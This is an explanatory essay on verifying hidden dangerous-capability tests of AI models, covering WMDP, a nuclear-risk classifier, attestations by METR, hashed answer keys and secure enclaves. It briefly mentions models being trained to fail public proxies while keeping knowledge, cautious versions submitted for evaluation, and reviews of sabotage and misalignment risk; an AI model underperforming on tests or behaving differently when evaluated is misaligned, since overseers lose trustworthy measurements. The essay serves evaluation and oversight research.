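Hidden tests can themselves be proxies. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an openly released coding model, divides its biology tests into public tests, private tests of skills with both harmful and legitimate uses, and private high-risk tests. The high-risk tests cover work directly related to harmful biological agents "or to intentional proxies of those agents", and two of them have "Proxy" in their names. An outsider therefore has to check whether the hidden questions match their description and how well they represent the real danger.

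### WMDP, a public proxy

Developers have often used a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), alongside their private tests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private tests had made it hard for other researchers to study how to reduce the risk. They spent more than $200,000 on multiple-choice questions designed to measure hazardous knowledge without containing it. The current version has 3,668 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, although some copies of the paper give a total of 4,157. The 3,668 questions are split into 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

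The questions are about "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous knowledge. If the baking school wanted to keep its sourdough recipe secret, it could ask about keeping yeast alive, which a baker has to learn first (a precursor). It could also ask about brewing, which uses similar knowledge (a neighbor), or kneading, one part of the process (a component). A student who knows none of this probably can't bake the loaf, but knowing all of it might not be enough.

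Li and colleagues began with accounts of how an attacker might use an AI model, and then had academics and consultants write questions that such an attacker would run into. At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of each question. The filtering for sensitive content had several steps:

- Experts flagged any question that they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it.
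- Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
- The team, with advice from outside lawyers, assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, presumably among the most relevant to the threat. Li and colleagues kept them private and used them to check the proxy. They tested two models before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove selected knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut one model's score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the other's from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing would give 25%. Both models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

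The results after unlearning are the more valuable half of this check because a developer could train a model to fail a public proxy while leaving the dangerous knowledge intact, and that did not happen here. But the check covered only two models, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points. The private questions also came from the same process as the public ones, so the check shows that the proxy tracks more sensitive knowledge of the same kind, but not that either set tracks practical ability.

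### Do WMDP scores track more realistic tests?

Because the questions are public, other researchers could look for faults in them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. It also tested three models on the answer options without the questions, and discarded the 405 items that all three still got right, leaving 868 of the 1,273. If the models had been guessing independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

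Such shortcuts may matter less for a strong model. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), a model scored 85.2% on the full biology set and 80.1% on an 811-question variant called WMDP-Bio-Robust. Still, an outsider can't run the longest-answer check on a withheld test, and its questions may well have similar faults.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) compared WMDP with the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. They considered WMDP much less informative because its questions often read like a science quiz, and noted that models had already scored near its ceiling. They suggested this may be because Li and colleagues designed it partly for research on unlearning.

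Li and colleagues had warned that a high score does not mean a model is dangerous, because the model may not be able to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They thought a low score was better evidence, since a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help much. Ho and Berg agree about low scores, but few leading models still get them.

Meta gave four models both the WMDP cybersecurity questions and several practical hacking tests, which allows a rough comparison. The practical tests included Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions; Hack The Box, which provides practice computers to break into; and private challenges that required the model to exploit flaws in software. Each model had ten attempts at each practical task.

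| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | Average share of Hack The Box steps completed | Private challenges solved, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. The Hack The Box results are much closer to the WMDP order, but in those tests the models received hints and none broke into any of the ten computers. With four models and so few tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results show that a reader with only the WMDP scores could easily choose the wrong model as the most capable hacker.

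In biology, the more realistic evidence concerns benchmarks in general. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied novices doing laboratory tasks with help from AI models, and found a gap between how well models do on benchmarks and how useful they are to novices. It also found that measuring progress step by step revealed effects that counting successes missed. The participants did the steps separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models are now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

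The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against extrapolating from one benchmark or one group of users. A lone attacker may gain mostly information and still lack the skill to use it, while an organized group may already have people with that skill. Even a proxy score that measured knowledge perfectly could therefore mean different things for different threats.

### The nuclear classifier

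In 2025, synthetic items let Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, work together on a classifier without showing each other their records. The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic needed to protect the privacy of its users' conversations. The classifier was meant to automatically separate worrying discussions of nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The test measured how well this safeguard labels conversations, not what Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

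NNSA staff had spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency used that work to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted its approach and repeated the cycle. The NNSA's check matters because Anthropic's staff might not know which technical details make a question worrying.

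The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The figures are weaker evidence for that than they appear. If the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed account for all its errors, about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 benign prompts, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could plausibly get through 80 without a false alarm. Benign conversations are far more common in real traffic. If there were 10,000 of them for every 10 concerning ones, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

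The classifier raised some false alarms once it was running on real traffic, a limited amount according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Events in the Middle East had made nuclear weapons a common topic, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was in use. Anthropic says the classifier performed well, but its announcement gives no error rates for real traffic.

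The company concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that are difficult to capture in synthetic data. The test's design probably added to the problem. The classifier was based on the NNSA's indicators and the prompts on the NNSA's examples, so both reflected the same ideas about what a worrying conversation looks like, and those ideas did not cover a sudden public interest in nuclear news.

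### Matching a look-alike to its original

A look-alike test can also be harder or easier than the original, and researchers at Scale AI published several ways to check for this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspected that models had seen the questions in GSM8k, a public set of school math problems, during training. They wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and compared models' scores on the two sets. A model that did worse on the new problems might have memorized some of the old ones, but only if the new problems were no harder.

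People wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that also took that many steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8k, because large numbers are harder for models.

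Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing. That difference is small enough to be chance.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each set. The average was 4.07 for GSM8k and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
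- They tested two models that predated GSM8k and so could not have memorized it. The scores on the two sets were about the same.

Each check would miss some differences. Problems can look alike and still differ in difficulty, and the 14 people solved only about 60 problems from each set in total. The old models are a useful comparison only if they could solve a reasonable number of the problems. But together, the checks make it unlikely that the new problems were much harder. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

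The checks worked partly because the original test was public. GSM1k was withheld to keep it out of training data, except for 50 problems that the team published as examples. With a hazardous test, the original is secret, so only someone with access to it could make the same comparisons. The difficulty of a school math problem can also be measured by its number of steps, but a question about laboratory know-how may have no comparable measure. A synthetic item on a hazardous subject must also be less dangerous to read than the original, so the two differ in the most important respect.

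A close match between two sets of questions does not show what readers would conclude from seeing one of them. The trial of STREAM by McCaslin and colleagues measured whether graders agreed about reporting quality, and people in the GSM1k study tried to tell two sets of problems apart. Neither study asked readers to judge a hidden test from an example and then compared their answers with the test itself.

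## How a stand-in can be tied to the hidden test

A stand-in can look right and still misdescribe the hidden test. Suppose the baking school publishes a sample question, an average score and a note that professional bakers wrote the exam. Many different exams would fit that description, including some very easy ones, and readers can't tell which one the candidates took. Researchers who use synthetic data can resolve similar doubts with a verification server, because they trust the agency that runs it. Readers of a model report are trying to check the organization that holds the records, so they need assurance from another source.

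Researchers and companies have proposed or tried several ways to tie a stand-in to the hidden test. In an attestation, an independent party that has seen the withheld material signs a statement about it. In a redacted outside review, an evaluator examines the developer's records and publishes conclusions, but the developer may remove some of the evidence. Hashing scrambles a test's answers so that people can check an answer without reading the key. Secure computing runs the test while hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

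| Method | Whom readers have to trust | What someone can verify | What stays hidden from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The party that signs | Whatever the statement covers | The omitted details |
| Redacted outside review | The reviewer, and the developer that supplies the records | Whether the developer's claims fit those records | The evidence that the developer redacts |
| Hashed answers | The experts who wrote the key, and whoever reports a score | Whether an answer matches the key | The answers, but not the questions |
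| Secure computing | The designers of the hardware or the cryptography | Which test ran on which model, and the score | The questions and the model |

### Attestation

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues excuses a missing detail only if the developer confirms in its model report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer also registers its danger threshold with an outside organization before running the test, so that the organization could confirm that the developer did not move the threshold afterward.

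An attestation's value depends on its wording. Readers learn little from "We have seen the omitted questions." A statement such as "We compared the sample question with the whole test and found it typical" would support the kind of claim about difficulty that readers can't check from a single example.

METR published several statements like this in 2025 and 2026. Lucas Sato of METR said that it had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, and that none of this affected its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what readers would miss. METR found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

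In March 2026, for a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

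Readers can learn from these statements whether the missing material would have changed METR's conclusions. The statements mostly concern what a model might do on its own and don't cover whether a published biology question resembles the hidden ones. Someone would need to know biology to attest to that. Anthropic now also uses SecureBio as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

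Some attestations have little independent checking behind them. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. It drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could edit, and signed off on the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can give the summary less weight. After its 2025 review, METR had warned that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the process.

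### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the fall of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The case shows how much readers can check when an evaluator sees a great deal but is allowed to publish only part of it, although it didn't involve a hidden set of test questions. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks from mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

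METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Readers can follow the part of the argument that uses a combined benchmark score. In METR's main analysis, that score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

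The conclusion also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, as in a statistical table with suppressed cells, but they have no totals from which to estimate what is missing.

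Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

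Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and gave the same reason to a UK House of Commons committee that had asked about them. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

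Anthropic's reason is coherent, since faster progress at other companies could be dangerous. But the redactions also help its business, and readers can't tell which of them it would have made for safety alone. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology tests at least allow for government agencies to see sensitive methods that the public can't.

The project also directly compared a public report with its private version. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

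METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was literally consistent with the private estimate, but someone who saw only that sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

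### Publishing scrambled answers

An older proposal is meant to work without a trusted reviewer. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes a test with public questions and hidden answers, in which anyone can still check a guess. The idea comes from password storage. Instead of keeping a password, a website can keep its hash, a string of characters that a one-way function computes from the password. The same password always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the password.

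Bricman's protocol has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions with short answers, combines each answer with its question, and hashes the result.
2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, then sends each expert the other experts' questions without the answers. The experts answer those they are confident about and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and those on which the hashes disagree.
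4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, along with the hashed answers.

The auditor never sees a readable answer, and a developer that takes the test sees one only if its model can already produce it. The check in step 3 catches a mistake made by one expert, but not one that all the experts share.

Answers have to be unambiguous because the smallest difference changes the hash completely. If the answer in the baking school's key is "rye flour", a candidate who writes "flour, rye" gets no credit. The method therefore suits the name of a chemical but not a long laboratory plan like the one in STREAM's redacted example.

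Answers also have to be hard to guess. An attacker can hash candidate answers until one matches, which takes at most two attempts for a yes-or-no question. Bricman defends against this by making hashing slow. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary 2023 processor computes about one hash a minute, so trying a list of 10,000 possible answers would take about a week. Including the question in each hash prevents the attacker from reusing the work on other questions.

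Language models weaken this defense because they can put the likeliest answers first, and they weaken it more as they improve. If the right answer is among a model's first hundred guesses, the search takes less than two hours. Bricman argues that a model able to narrow the list this far could be said to have some of the knowledge already. That is a fair judgment of the model, but he also concedes that confirming an answer could be valuable to someone with bad intentions.

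The questions are exposed in any case. Bricman recognized the attention hazard, including the risk that conspicuously hiding the answers would make people more eager to find them. He considered adding many less sensitive questions as decoys, but these would also make the score less informative. If only ten of 100 questions are high-stakes, a model could score 90% while missing all ten, or score 10% by answering only those ten correctly.

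Bricman also considered a future version that would reveal only how many answers are correct. He admitted that even this would leak information about the answers, since an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the count changes, as contestants can with a leaderboard.

Hashing fixes the answer key, because a publisher that later changed an answer would also have to change its hash. But it can't show that a reported score is true, since a developer could run the test privately, get a high score and announce a low one. Bricman therefore considered his protocol useful only to people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do. That excludes developers who would misreport a score, who worry auditors most.

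### Secure computing

One possible remedy for false scores is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Bricman speculated that a developer might one day use one to prove that it had run a particular model on the right questions and compared the results with the right hashes, though in 2023 he thought much work remained.

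Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the wider problem that such tools would have to solve. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_M the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same things for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

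P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer wants to keep under tight control. The developer may want to see the questions, perhaps to investigate a surprising result, but the evaluator wants to keep them out of the next model's training data.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that research on outside access has focused on protecting developers and largely neglected evaluators. Their example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. They say OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the benchmark's "semi-private" questions because these had to pass through OpenAI's own interface.

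The evaluator also needs to know which model it is testing. A developer has a commercial reason to submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let people check whether the tested and released versions are the same without revealing how the model works. This helps only if the developer can't attach the same identifier to a different model.

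Another tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can process data without letting the machine's operator read it. In principle, the developer could load its model and the evaluator could load its questions, and only the score would come out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, notes that enclaves require all the parties to be online at the same time. It predicts that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before people can rely on them at scale.

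Better protection for evaluators could leave the public knowing less. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may want to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions, so that developers don't build models to suit the test. An evaluator also has to leave anything it hides for this reason out of its public description.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also proposes a common scale for evaluators' access, which combines how deeply they can examine the model with how much the developer tells them.

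| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

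The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that involves. The paper matches AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

Deeper access to the model mainly improves the evaluator's own tests. For example, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read how likely it is to choose each option on a multiple-choice question, instead of asking the question many times. Deeper access does little to show whether the developer ran its own tests as described, because checking that requires internal records.

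METR's work at Anthropic shows that the two kinds of access don't always go together. METR received extensive internal records, but Brinsa reports that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. That combination doesn't fit any of the three levels, so readers would have learned less from a single label than from a description of each kind of access.

The length of access also matters. Evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be long enough to run a prepared test, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result or design a new test.

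### Objections

Under each of these arrangements, the public has to rely on a small number of people. METR's team was small, and Brinsa notes that its members did not all agree on the main conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views, and she wrote before the assessment of Anthropic appeared.

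She was discussing the risk that people lose control of AI, a field where she says companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled on methods of measurement. A multiple-choice biology test is easier to audit because it has a definite score. But deciding how much danger that score indicates still takes judgment, and an outsider who can't see the evidence can't dispute that judgment.

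Evaluators also depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its assessment, although it used free computing credits from Anthropic. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for information, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR criticized Anthropic's February and August reports, which suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from raising objections.

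A developer that controls redactions can remove only the alarming evidence. METR can partly counter this through its right to disclose that a finding depends on redacted material. A veto over publication is harder to defend against. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. But readers only see such a statement when the developer allows publication, so the published, unredacted reviews would look the same whether or not the developer had blocked others. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

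Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is more than six months of one person's work, which is a lot to spend on one question at one company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that external access also takes up the developer's staff time and creates a risk that an evaluator leaks secrets or carries knowledge from one company to another. It suggests precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and a dedicated liaison, and concludes that they can probably keep the risks manageable.

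An organization that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March. In May, they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

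Even a perfect link between a stand-in and a hidden test would not make the test good. An enclave could prove that a model scored 40% on a particular set of questions, but the questions could still be irrelevant to the threat, or the answer key could contain errors. Anthropic doubts that its DNA-design test predicts whether a design would work biologically, and a signed statement that the company ran the test exactly as described would not remove that doubt. A signed statement can help with this only if the signer understands the subject, has read the questions and says whether they measure the danger.
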